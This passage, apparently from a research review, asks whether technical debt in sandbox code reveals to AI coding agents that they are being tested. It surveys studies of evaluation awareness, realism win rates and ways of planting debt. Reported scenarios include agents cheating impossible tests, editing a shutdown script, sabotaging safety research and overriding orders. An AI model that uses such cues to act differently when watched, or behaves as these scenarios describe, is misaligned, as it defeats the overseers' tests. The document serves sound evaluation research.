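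The code may matter less than these other traces. If AI-written functions are as similar to human ones as Mao and colleagues found, an evaluator gains little by imitating the structure of 2015 code in a sandbox dated 2026. Checking that the dates, names, commit sizes and agent files are consistent with each other is more useful. A program that a company has maintained since 2015 should have older files written in older styles, and perhaps some recent changes by an agent. If an instruction file lists tests for agents to run, those tests should exist.

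Growing AI use also makes it more plausible that a sandbox written by a model is a real project. Code with long descriptive names, many comments and a few rewritten helper functions would have looked odd in 2015, but it is now common in real projects. The evaluator would still have to present the code as recent, because a model's style in a file supposedly last changed in 2016 would show that the date is false.

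Most of the published figures for TODO comments, clones and smells in earlier sections come from code that people wrote before coding agents existed. They remain a reasonable guide to older files, but nobody has yet repeated the main surveys on projects that began in 2025 or 2026. For a sandbox set in the present, an evaluator should therefore choose reference repositories from the same period.

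## Whether tidy code reveals a test

Differences between sandbox code and real code matter to an evaluator only if a model notices them and takes them as signs of a test. Kissane and colleagues found that tests became much harder to recognise when they contained real prompts, tools and codebases, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of technical debt separately. The task an agent receives can also reveal a test, whatever the code looks like.

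### Counting how often a test passes for real

Kissane and colleagues measured realism with the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which a judge model ranks a test transcript as more realistic than a real one. A transcript records one session, including the user's messages, the agent's actions and the output of its tools. The judge, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives both transcripts and a note explaining that one comes from a synthetic evaluation and the other from a real user.

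Suppose a judge compares one test transcript with each of 25 real ones and picks the test as more realistic in 8 of the 25 pairs. The realism win rate is 8/25, or 32%. The rate would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell tests from real sessions, and 0% if it always recognised the test.

The main experiment used 25 real transcripts of Kissane's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Pairing each with 50 tests gives 1,250 pairs. The tests won 4.6% of the pairs (about 58) when the auditor had to invent everything, and 32.8% (410) with real prompts, tools and codebases.

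A judge's ability to tell a test transcript from a real one can be measured even if the agent never mentions a suspicion. But the judge is told that one transcript is a test and can compare the two, and an agent at work has neither advantage. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the judge's ability to spot tests as closer to an upper bound on evaluation awareness, and the rate at which agents mention a test unprompted as the lower bound.

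Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness*, compared ten tests with ten real chats in both orders and found that judges also favoured whichever transcript came second. The tests' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher in second place than in first with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had the same bias on tests built with Kissane and colleagues' real material.

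Menon also asked the judges to score each transcript on its own. No test had a higher average score than any real chat, so comparing the scores would give a win rate of 0%. A win rate therefore applies only to the judge and procedure that produced it, and can't be compared directly with a rate from another study. The 32.8% could still be right for a debugging task, because Menon's tests involved threats of shutdown and hidden monitoring, which are easy to tell from ordinary chats.

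### What real codebases add

Kissane and colleagues used five scenarios, with ten tests each. In each scenario, the agent had to fix a bug in a different kind of software, such as a plotting library or a database tool. One of the project's own tests contained a condition that no correct code could satisfy, and the user asked the agent not to change the tests. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would reward hack, here meaning cheat to make the test pass instead of fixing the code.

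The study compared four versions of Petri. In the default version, the auditor invented the whole environment. Another version added Anthropic's realism filter, which checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one looks implausible. The other two let the auditor copy real system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its model) and real definitions of the agent's tools, but only one of them also supplied codebases.

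Real prompts and tools substantially raised the win rate even without the codebases, so the full rise from 4.6% to 32.8% overstates the effect of realistic code. The difference between the last two versions is the best available estimate of that effect, but it reflects entire codebases, of which technical debt is only a part.

The codebases also suited the scenarios unusually well. For the plotting scenario, for example, the auditor had a real bug from Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the researchers tried scenarios that matched the available codebases less closely, realism was only slightly worse. The auditor often found a relevant enough section of a codebase, but it was also more likely to ignore the real code and invent its own. The small drop in realism is weak evidence that invented code does not always reveal a test, because the comparison didn't separate the tests with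 invented code from the others.

Petri's *Resources* documentation page describes the codebases as public GitHub repositories, some with added bugs, impossible tests or security flaws. It advises the auditor to "Copy, don't create", because real material has "accumulated complexity" that makes it feel authentic. Technical debt is part of that complexity, but real codebases differ from invented ones in many other ways. Their files call functions that exist, their error messages match the code, and they contain far more detail than an auditor is likely to invent in a few seconds. A model may also recognise Matplotlib's code from its training.

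In these audits, no computer runs the agent's commands. When the agent opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents, unless it has a real codebase and can send a stored file unchanged. Some of the gain may therefore come from the auditor having to make up less. That part of the gain might not appear in a sandbox where the files are stored on a real machine, even if a model generated them.

The benefit of real material also depends on the model. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried Kissane and colleagues' method on 24 coding scenarios, most of them high-stakes, such as a chance for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The method did not raise the win rate above 1% when GPT-5.5 was both agent and judge.

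### What "too clean" could mean

To find out how the judge recognised tests, Kissane and colleagues examined its reasoning in one scenario, a general search for reward hacking during debugging. They skimmed the reasoning and picked four features the judge often cited: a transcript that was "too clean", unrealistic user behaviour, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. A second model then checked which of the four the judge had cited each time it correctly identified a test.

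When the auditor had real resources, the judge cited "too clean" much less often. It also cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often, although the resources included no user messages. Perhaps having a believable project helps the auditor write more believable requests.

"Too clean" describes whole transcripts and does not necessarily refer to technical debt. It could also mean that every command worked the first time or that the user's request was perfectly worded, and the researchers did not divide the label further. The real resources were also supplied together, so a more complicated system prompt could have made transcripts look less clean even if the code had not changed.

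Another limitation is that the count includes only tests the judge caught. If real code makes some tests pass as real, those tests drop out of the count, leaving only tests that the judge caught for other reasons. The drop in "too clean" therefore shows how the reasons for detection changed, but not how many more tests passed because of the real code.

A judge's stated reason may not be what determined its ranking. In an example from Menon, Sonnet 4.5 judged the same transcript in both positions. When the transcript appeared first, the judge wrote that it "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation", but when it appeared second, the judge said it reflected a genuine implementation "with standard engineering practices". The judge apparently treated the same orderly work as evidence for either conclusion. "Too clean" may sometimes be a reason the judge gives after it has already reached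 its answer.

### Suspicion from the environment and from the task

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Environment-driven suspicion comes from flaws in the simulated surroundings, such as an odd user or an implausible tool result, while task-driven suspicion comes from what the model has to do. Tidy code can cause only the environment-driven kind. If an agent has to correct a rounding error in a billing program, only the environment can make the job look like a test. But an agent that finds an unprotected script that will soon shut it down may suspect a test even in a perfect copy of a company's repository.

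The researchers, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, separated the two by giving the auditor ordinary tasks. They had a model summarise the tasks in records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, then used Petri to simulate sessions with the same tasks. They had also given Petri a detailed imitation of Claude Code's system prompt and tools. The models then saw pairs of sessions, one simulated and one real, and had to pick which was the test.

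Two of the three models tested this way did worse than chance at recognising the simulations, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The auditor still made up the tool results, including the contents of files, so this is important evidence against the idea that tidy code reliably reveals a test.

The result is limited to models from 2025, and newer ones may be more perceptive. The institute's staff may also have been working on small, new projects with little technical debt, in which case invented code would have looked similar to their real code. A company's ten-year-old billing system could be harder to imitate.

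The models were much better at recognizing tests when the task was unusual. In a second set of scenarios, the agent was supposedly helping an AI company with safety research and had opportunities to sabotage it. All the tested models could tell these sessions from real ones, and they often gave the unusual sensitivity of the situation as a reason. The improved system prompt and tools couldn't make the task look ordinary, but they made some difference, since Sonnet 4.5 found the new version less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of pairs.

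In the same environment, agents also mentioned tests unprompted more often when the research concerned AI safety than when it had an everyday aim, such as better performance in mathematics.

Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a shutdown scenario. An agent working on a long programming project received an alert that a new model would soon replace it, and it had permission to edit the shutdown script. They compared these tests with 30 real transcripts, including harmful requests and conversations with users in unusual situations, so that an alarming subject alone would not identify the test.

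| Version of the shutdown test | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original scenario with real resources | Near 0% |
| Rewritten scenario | 15.0% |
| Rewritten scenario with real resources | 19.3% |

Making the scenario more detailed and plausible helped far more than the real resources did. An evaluator with limited time for a test like this should improve the scenario before adding TODO comments to the code.

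A test isn't always misleading when the task itself makes an agent suspect it is being tested. Souly and colleagues point out that if agents do the same kind of task in real use, they should be just as suspicious there. The problem is greatest for rare, high-stakes situations that agents have not yet faced in real use.

### Re-creating real coding tasks

Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the experiment on ordinary tasks with newer models and found a larger gap. They collected 50 real Claude Code sessions from research fellows and gave the auditor the first user message from each. The auditor simulated the rest, and a judge, which was the same model as the agent, compared each re-creation with the original session. It judged every pair in both orders, which made 100 comparisons per model. The researchers cut the sessions off before the user's second message, so almost everything after the opening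 request was the agent's own work and the results of its commands.

Two methods aimed to make the re-creations more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts each step, a copy of the agent's model criticises the draft's realism, and the auditor revises it. The same model then chooses the version that looks most like real use. The second method, DISH, runs the agent inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, which supplies its usual system prompt, tool definitions and reminders. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

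Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model. DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of the four models and did not help with Opus 4.7. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the rate stayed below 20% with either method. Combining the methods was not consistently better than using the stronger one alone.

These results are the best indirect evidence that code might reveal a test to a current model. The task was the same in each pair, so it can't explain the gap. With DISH, the system prompt and tools were also real. Most of what remained artificial was the tool output, which includes the source files the agent reads, as well as folder listings, error messages and test results. The researchers did not determine which of these the judge noticed, so a missing file or an impossible error message could have mattered more than a lack of duplicated code.

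The researchers also compared each re-creation with all 50 real sessions, most of which had different tasks.

| Agent and judge | Default Petri | DISH | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 21.8% | 22.2% | 32.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 29.0% | 27.1% |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of these models, could hardly distinguish the re-creations from real sessions even without either method. The larger and newer models were much better at it. An evaluator who checks a sandbox with one model therefore can't assume that the next model will also fail to distinguish it from a real session.

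Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were also better at recognising a re-creation when it was shown next to the original session than next to sessions with other tasks. This makes sense because differences in the surroundings stand out when the task is the same. An agent at work never sees the original, so the figures in the table may better reflect its actual situation.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) avoided much of the simulation by starting with a real session. They cut it off partway and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. A judge compared the results with 30 other real sessions. The continuations had a win rate of 42%, almost the same as the 43% for the real sessions they came from, whereas tests the auditor built from scratch reached 29%. Part of the reason may be that each continuation began with a long stretch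 of genuine work.

Agents had written all the code in the sessions that Lim and Neo continued. Real sessions with no human-written code can therefore look almost as realistic as other real sessions. This supports the earlier point that a sandbox set in 2026 doesn't need to imitate human code from 2015.

The few suspicions that agents expressed in these tests were about specific details. In 900 continuations, no agent stated that it was in a test, and five showed some uncertainty. One of them, Kimi K3, wondered whether a locked file was a "test/sandbox mechanism" and also remarked that an identifier the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value". Both comments were about details that didn't seem to belong in a working project, not about tidy code. Badly planted technical debt could add the same kind of fault.

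### Real work that looks like a test

When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked harmful requests as less realistic than routine coding, even though real users had written both. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. The researchers also gave real users' harmful opening messages to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and both mentioned the possibility of a test in only about 1% of responses.

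A model can take an ordinary file as evidence of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often inferred from a `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds instructions for a coding agent, that the person maintaining a real repository was an AI. Yet Robbes and colleagues found agent files in nearly half of active new projects. A sandbox builder who includes such a file is copying real practice but might still make some models more suspicious.

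Faithfully copied technical debt could mislead a model in the same way, particularly if it is right beside the code the model has to change. Published rates of debt can't show whether it does, because they measure the debt in repositories, not what models predict repositories will contain.

### Realism and misbehaviour

If agents often behave better when they recognise a test, making tests more realistic should reveal more misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when tests were more realistic. The rate rose slightly for the older Sonnet 3.7, which was known for frequent reward hacking, but the uncertainty was large.

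The result with Sonnet 4.5 has at least two possible explanations. The model may cheat at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test. Or, as the researchers suggest, it may change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that a session is real. Even their most realistic tests lost about two thirds of their comparisons, so the experiment may never have made the model that certain.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried critique refinement on 149 scenarios that covered much more than coding. Two judge models scored how concerning each agent's behaviour was.

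| Agent | Realism win rate, default Petri | Realism win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

These changes can't be attributed to suspicion alone, because critique refinement also made the scenarios longer and less blunt, with less pressure on the agent. In one default test, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station, found evidence of false reports and alerted the regulator against a direct order. In the refined version, nobody gave that order, no emissions exceeded the legal limit and the plant manager was available, so GPT-5.5 had less reason to act drastically whether or not it believed the scenario. It raised a single alert through the approved channel and left the reporting decision to management.

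Refinement can have the opposite effect, as it did with Sonnet 4.6. In a default test, the agent worked for a website that openly sold illegal drugs, and it refused to help a customer. In the refined version, the system prompt resembled an ordinary online shop's, and the customer asked about reliable sellers. Sonnet 4.6 provided a ranked list before it recognised what it was doing and stopped.

DISH is a closer comparison for someone improving a sandbox, because it changes the agent's surroundings more than it changes the request. In the coding scenarios, concerning behaviour rose slightly with DISH for most models and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

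Ahlqvist and colleagues report that Lindner and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini agents with Gram, an auditing system similar to Petri, and found that measured sabotage fell to nearly zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. The results for Claude point the other way, but the two don't contradict each other, since the models and scenarios differed and removing the nudges could explain much of the fall. Still, the Gemini result shows that an unrealistic test can exaggerate misbehaviour as well as hide it. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary by Ahlqvist's team, also notes that lower evaluation awareness goes with more misbehaviour in Claude models and less in some others.

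An evaluator who adds believable technical debt therefore can't predict whether the agent will misbehave more, less or equally often. A change in behaviour wouldn't prove that the debt made the agent less suspicious, because messier code can also make the task harder.

### No experiment isolates technical debt

A search found no experiment that varies only the amount of technical debt and measures whether a model suspects it is being tested. The closest is *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which varies how clean the code is while keeping the agent and task the same. It measures whether agents complete the task and how much effort they use, but not whether they think the task is real.

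Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would take a real repository, make a second version without its TODO comments, duplicated code and dead code, and check that both versions pass the same tests. An agent would then do the same ordinary task in each, with the same system prompt and tools. If a judge ranked the sessions with tidied code as less realistic, whichever version was shown first, that would be good evidence that missing technical debt arouses suspicion. Tidying a real repository instead of generating a clean one would avoid the many other differences between real and generated code.

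Scoring only whole sessions might not reveal whether realistic debt makes code more convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a companion to Kissane and colleagues' study, reports that a tool for writing user messages made the first message of a test more realistic but did not improve the realism of the full transcript. Realistic debt could likewise make a file more convincing without visibly affecting a session that contains many other signs of a test. Researchers would therefore need to ask judges about the files alone as well as the complete sessions. They should also record which files the agent opened.

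## Experiments that add or remove debt

Several research groups have added or removed technical debt in code and recorded how agents worked, but not whether the agents suspected they were being tested. Debt usually made the work longer, and in some experiments it also made agents fail more often. An evaluator who adds debt to make a test look real may therefore change what the test measures.

### Two versions of the same program

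*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, by Priyansh Trivedi and Olivier Schmitt, uses minimal pairs, each made up of two versions of a repository with the same architecture, dependencies and behaviour but different amounts of debt. Comparing a messy project with a separate tidy one shows little about debt, because the two differ in many other ways. Trivedi and Schmitt measured cleanliness by the number of SonarQube warnings, and both work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube.

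The study used six pairs of repository versions, three mainly in Java and three mainly in Python. Three of the six pairs came from SonarSource's private code, which the tested model can't have seen in training. AI agents created the second version in each pair in one of two ways.

The researchers' Slopify pipeline degrades a clean repository to produce code that a team without reviews or linters might have written. One agent gets the program to build and its tests to pass, and writes down the commands that worked. Another looks through the folders and describes those worth degrading. A third then adds violations of selected SonarQube rules, one folder at a time. The pipeline reruns the tests after each round and rejects any change that breaks them. The agents duplicated logic, added dead code, inlined helper functions, and sometimes merged several modules into one file.

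Vibeclean starts with a repository that became messy naturally. After one agent got the program and its tests running, a second agent worked through SonarQube's warnings module by module, rerunning the tests as it went. The second agent deleted commented-out code and dead branches, replaced repeated text with shared constants, and split up some very large functions, but left a few of the largest alone.

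| Repository | Pipeline | Warnings per 1,000 lines (cleaner / messier) | Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines (cleaner / messier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sonar-sca | Slopify | 0.7 / 20.7 | 31 / 57 |
| sonar-caas-poc | Slopify | 0.6 / 27.2 | 180 / 219 |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | Slopify | 4.4 / 34.4 | 34 / 217 |
| commons-bcel | Vibeclean | 12.6 / 49.5 | 103 / 108 |
| genie | Vibeclean | 1.3 / 10.8 | 22 / 24 |
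| ckan | Vibeclean | 7.5 / 27.5 | 69 / 77 |

Slopify changed the structure of the code much more than Vibeclean did, raising complexity by 22% to more than 500%, while Vibeclean lowered it by 5% to 9%. The Vibeclean pairs are better evidence about natural debt because their messier versions are the real projects.

Both versions of a pair had to pass the same tests, with small adjustments where restructured code required them. This rules out most differences in behavior that would affect a task, though it doesn't prove that the two versions always behave alike.

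The researchers then prepared 33 tasks. Thirteen led the agent into very complex functions or classes, and 14 required changes in several modules. The other six were calibration tasks in code that was identical in both versions. Each description gave the required behaviour but named no files, so the agent had to find the right code itself. Hidden tests checked the result through the program's public interface, such as its command line, so they worked regardless of the code's internal structure. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a reference solution passed the hidden tests in both versions and that the unchanged code failed them.

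### What cleaner code changed

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times in each version, for 660 runs in total. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner code and 92.1% in the messier code, which is practically the same. In the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back 34% less often to files it had already read and edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as uncertainty about an earlier edit, which is plausible but untested.

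The token savings are less certain than the drop in returns to edited files. Excluding the calibration tasks, the agent read fewer tokens in the cleaner version on 16 tasks and more on 11. Tasks that involved several modules took 10.7% fewer input tokens in cleaner code, but tasks in complex functions took 1.8% more, perhaps because splitting up a large function gives the agent more places to look. The calibration tasks took 3.8% more, although the relevant code was identical, so a difference of a few percent can easily be due to chance. The agent returned to edited files less often in the cleaner version of all six repositories.

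SonarSource has a commercial interest in showing that clean code saves money, and its employees chose the repositories, built both versions and wrote the tasks. The company has less to gain from the finding that clean code did not help the agent succeed.

The researchers also checked whether comments explained the results. In four pairs, they made the two versions' comments more alike and removed nearly all TODO and FIXME markers and markers that switch off linter warnings. Two of these pairs already had similar amounts of comment text, so the markers were the main change. The results for these two pairs changed only slightly. In one, the cleaner version had used 29.0% fewer input tokens and now used 30.6% fewer. In the other, it had used 5.2% more and now used 3.0% more.

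Trivedi and Schmitt conclude that such markers have a negligible effect on how agents work. Their test supports only a weaker claim, because they removed the markers from both versions. If TODO comments added the same amount of work to both, removing them would not change the difference between the versions. Still, a few TODO comments seem less likely to alter a task than duplicated logic or a tangled function.

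Another study with a link to a code-quality company supports the token result. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review and fix 465 pull requests from 246 repositories. Most of the researchers are at Lund University, but Borg also works for CodeScene, which produces the ten-point Code Health score used in the study. Each additional point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The association disappeared when the researchers accounted for file size, so agents may use more tokens on messy files mainly because those files are longer.

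The unchanged success rate may not apply to weaker models. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports how often code still passed its tests after a model refactored it. With a medium-sized Qwen model, 81% of files with good Code Health scores passed, compared with 72% of files with poor scores. With Claude Sonnet, the rates were 87% and 84%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Planted code that agents noticed

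Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, altered repositories more aggressively. They used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of real software problems for testing coding agents. A program applied three of 14 kinds of behaviour-preserving change to each copy of a repository. Some resembled ordinary edits, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement. Others added dead code, including decoys that contained words from the task description and would turn up when the agent searched for those words.

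The researchers tested four models in two agent programs on two sets of tasks, for a total of 16 combinations. The success rate fell in 13 of them, significantly in six, and the largest average drop was 6.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4% to 23% more in the altered code. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the task and was misled by unused strings.

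These results are worse than Trivedi and Schmitt's, probably because the changes always affected the files the agent had to edit. Many of the changes, such as wrapping a condition in `not not`, were also stranger than ordinary debt. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what badly chosen additions can do than of what natural debt does.

It also provides direct evidence that agents can notice planted code. When early versions contained too many decoys, agents often detected the changes and restored the original repository, which made the measurement useless. The researchers then limited how many files each decoy could appear in, but MiniMax M2.5 still looked through one repository's history, found that the latest commit had added the odd code, and reverted it. Agents can notice altered code without suspecting a test, and Mahmud and colleagues did not measure suspicion, but the reversions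 show that these agents did not accept the planted code as part of the project.

Changing a well-known repository can also lower a model's success rate because the model had memorized the original, regardless of any change in debt. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found signs that models had memorized more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Disguising the repositories by changing names, the order of functions and some of the code lowered success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the new names caused most of the drop. On 110 tasks published after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the same changes did not affect that model's success rate, which stayed at 17.3%, although it read 22% more tokens.

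An agent may do worse in a public repository with added debt because it no longer recognises the code. A private repository avoids most of this problem.

### Outdated instructions

Debt in documentation can affect agents too. They receive a project's instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of every session. If the code changes and nobody updates the file, agents can end up looking for a folder that no longer exists.

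*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three such lines from active projects. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that the team had since moved. Another listed the steps for adding a component but gave an outdated folder for the new code. The third gave a file as the location of code that was no longer there. After these lines became outdated, developers edited the three instruction files 2, 4 and 13 times without correcting the errors.

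The researchers ran each of 22 bug-fixing tasks with the line outdated, with it corrected and with it deleted. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 732 runs in total. The table shows in how many runs the agent used the old path.

| Line | Left outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
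| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents ignored the outdated code location because the tasks were deliberately designed not to require that file, so this result doesn't show that agents generally ignore locations. They ran the outdated command almost every time because every bug fix ends with a test. The procedure mattered most when the bug report was vague. If the report named the faulty function, Haiku used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs.

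Agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated lines and 240 of 244 with the corrected ones, so success rates alone show no effect from the outdated lines. In each of four tasks with the test command, all of Sonnet's runs produced the same fix, character for character.

The failed tests were also easy to miss. Agents usually ran the command in a form like this, in which `tail` shortens the output to its last few lines:

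```
pytest tests/ifds | tail -20
```

The folder `tests/ifds` no longer existed, so `pytest` ran no tests and returned an error. The shell still reported success, because it normally reports the status of the last command in such a chain, and `tail` had successfully printed the error message. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

Agents nearly always recovered, usually within a few steps. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but this difference was not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Agents mentioned the problem in their final reports in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an old path, and none corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would run into the same problem.

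Other outdated instructions do affect the result. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file and the existing code followed different conventions, such as two ways of storing money. Agents followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents followed a written standard over the existing code on every decision where the two conflicted, even when the standard required worse code.

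The difference is probably that an agent gets an error as soon as it uses a wrong path, while code written to an outdated convention may still run. An evaluator therefore can't predict how much an instruction will matter just from knowing that it is outdated.

### How debt can distort a test

Technical debt is a confounder in agent tests. It may make the repository look more real, but it may also make the task harder or give the agent a different reason to act.

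Suppose an evaluator is testing whether an agent deliberately does poor work on a billing program. The task is to change how the program rounds tax, and the evaluator has added a second copy of the rounding loop in another file. An agent that changes only one copy may seem to be doing poor work on purpose when it just didn't find the other.

Outdated instructions could cause similar mistakes. If an agent runs a command that tests nothing and then reports that its fix passed, a judge might record that report as a lie. A test of whether agents stay within their assigned task might count Codex CLI's rewrites as misconduct, even though the agent was following the project's own instructions. In a test of cheating, debt could make cheating more attractive by making the honest solution harder, even if the agent is just as suspicious as before.

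Evaluators don't have to remove all debt. Real repositories contain duplicated code and outdated instructions, and handling them is part of how agents behave in real use. But if the results change after an evaluator adds debt, the evaluator needs to know why.

### Comparing clean and indebted versions

A paired control can help separate these effects. The evaluator runs the same task on clean code and on code with added debt, then scores both suspicion and behaviour, the two outcomes that Kissane and colleagues recorded.

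Trivedi and Schmitt's checks are a good basis for the two versions, especially the shared reference solution and the calibration tasks. Any difference between the versions on the calibration tasks gives a rough estimate of how much results differ by chance.

The behaviour score should cover the conduct under test, such as cheating. It should also cover whether the agent succeeded, its tool calls, and the files it read and changed. These additional measures show whether debt made the work harder.

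An evaluator needs more than one measure of whether the agent suspects a test. Souly and colleagues searched transcripts for unprompted mentions of a test. They also loaded finished sessions back into the model and asked it whether they were evaluations. Asking afterwards avoids giving the agent the idea during the task. The evaluator can also calculate each version's realism win rate against the same real sessions, showing every pair in both orders to offset the order bias that Menon found.

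The agent's own work complicates these experiments because it affects how real a session looks. In messy code, an agent may run more failed commands and reread more files, and a judge may find that session more realistic even if the code wasn't convincing. Having the judge also rate the source files alone would help detect this.

| Suspicion in the indebted version | Conduct under test | Likely explanation |
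|---|---|---|
| Lower | Unchanged | The debt added realism, but the agent's conduct didn't depend on it |
| Unchanged | Changed | The debt changed the task |
| Lower | Changed | Realism, a changed task or both |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The debt made no detectable difference |

To investigate the third result, the evaluator can add a version that puts the debt in files the agent is likely to read but doesn't need to change. If suspicion drops in this version too but conduct doesn't change, the difficulty of working through the debt is the more likely explanation. If conduct changes as much as before, reduced suspicion becomes a more likely explanation.

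These experiments need many runs because agents' results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. With 20 runs per version, Mahmud and colleagues could usually detect a change on a single task only if it was at least about 25 percentage points. Detecting smaller effects requires results from many tasks.

It also matters how the evaluator divides the runs. Debt can go in different places, so one clean repository can have many indebted variants. If the evaluator runs each variant *K* times, for a total of *R* runs, the variance of the estimated success rate is

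(*K*σ² + ν) / *R*

where σ² is the variance in the true success rate between variants and ν is the average variance from the agent's own randomness. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the variants and 50% on the other half, which gives σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.17. Twenty variants with one run each have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Four variants with five runs each have one of about 14 points, for the same number of runs. Using many variants also makes it less likely that one oddly placed piece of debt determines the result.

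## How to add debt to a sandbox repository credibly

An evaluator can add technical debt to a sandbox by keeping the debt that real code already contains, by degrading clean code without changing what it does, or by having agents extend a program until debt builds up. Researchers have used all three methods, mostly to train smell detectors or to test coding agents. None of them measured whether the added debt looked real to a model, so much of the advice below is inferred from related work.

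### Keeping the debt in real code

The simplest method is to put the test into an existing repository and change as little else as possible. The repository's workarounds already refer to real libraries, its duplicated code has already diverged, and its commit history shows who wrote what. Kissane and colleagues' results favour real codebases, although debt may account for little of the gain.

The model may recognise a public repository from its training. Reducing the repository's size can also damage the code. If an evaluator cuts a 400,000-line project to 20,000 lines, some functions lose their callers and become dead code, and some clones lose their matching copies. A comment such as "same bug as in the importer" may now refer to a module that no longer exists. Taking one complete service with its tests avoids much of this damage.

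The evaluator also has to find out what debt the repository contains, and the number of warnings is a poor measure of it. Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, ran Pylint on 232,715 Python methods from popular repositories and found at least one smell in 34% of them. In their final collection, 88% of the smells were names that broke a convention. They had already dropped five rules because manual checks showed that almost none of the warnings from those rules were correct.

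### Degrading clean code

An evaluator can degrade clean code by reversing a refactoring. For example, a developer might shorten a method by moving part of it into a new one. To reverse this, the evaluator copies the new method's statements back into the method that calls it.

Zhang and Kishi (2026), in *SACS*, used such edits to build a collection of smelly Java code. They merged methods to make long ones, merged classes to make large ones, and moved methods into the wrong class to create feature envy, a smell in which a method mostly uses another class's data. Merged methods of more than 30 lines went straight into the collection, and a developer reviewed the shorter ones. For example, merging two 20-line methods gives about 39 lines, which needs no review, but merging a 12-line method with a 10-line one gives about 21, so a developer has to decide whether the result is too long.

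Zhang and Kishi set aside natural code from six other projects, with no generated smells, to evaluate detectors. Developers read this code and judged 5.7% of the methods too long and 7.4% of the classes too large. These rates are a useful check on how many smells to add to a Java sandbox.

*SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to add code smells to seven well-known Python projects, including pandas and NumPy. The researchers split the work into two stages because an agent left to search freely tends to choose places in the first files it opens. In the first stage, a filter kept only files of more than 500 lines, and the agent picked suitable places in them without editing anything. In the second, the agent added the smell. If the relevant tests failed, it received the error messages and tried again, and the researchers discarded any case that still failed.

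This produced 294 cases, which changed an average of 233 lines in 3.8 files. The tests are good evidence that most of the code still worked, but nobody compared the planted smells with natural ones. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their cases resemble one another.

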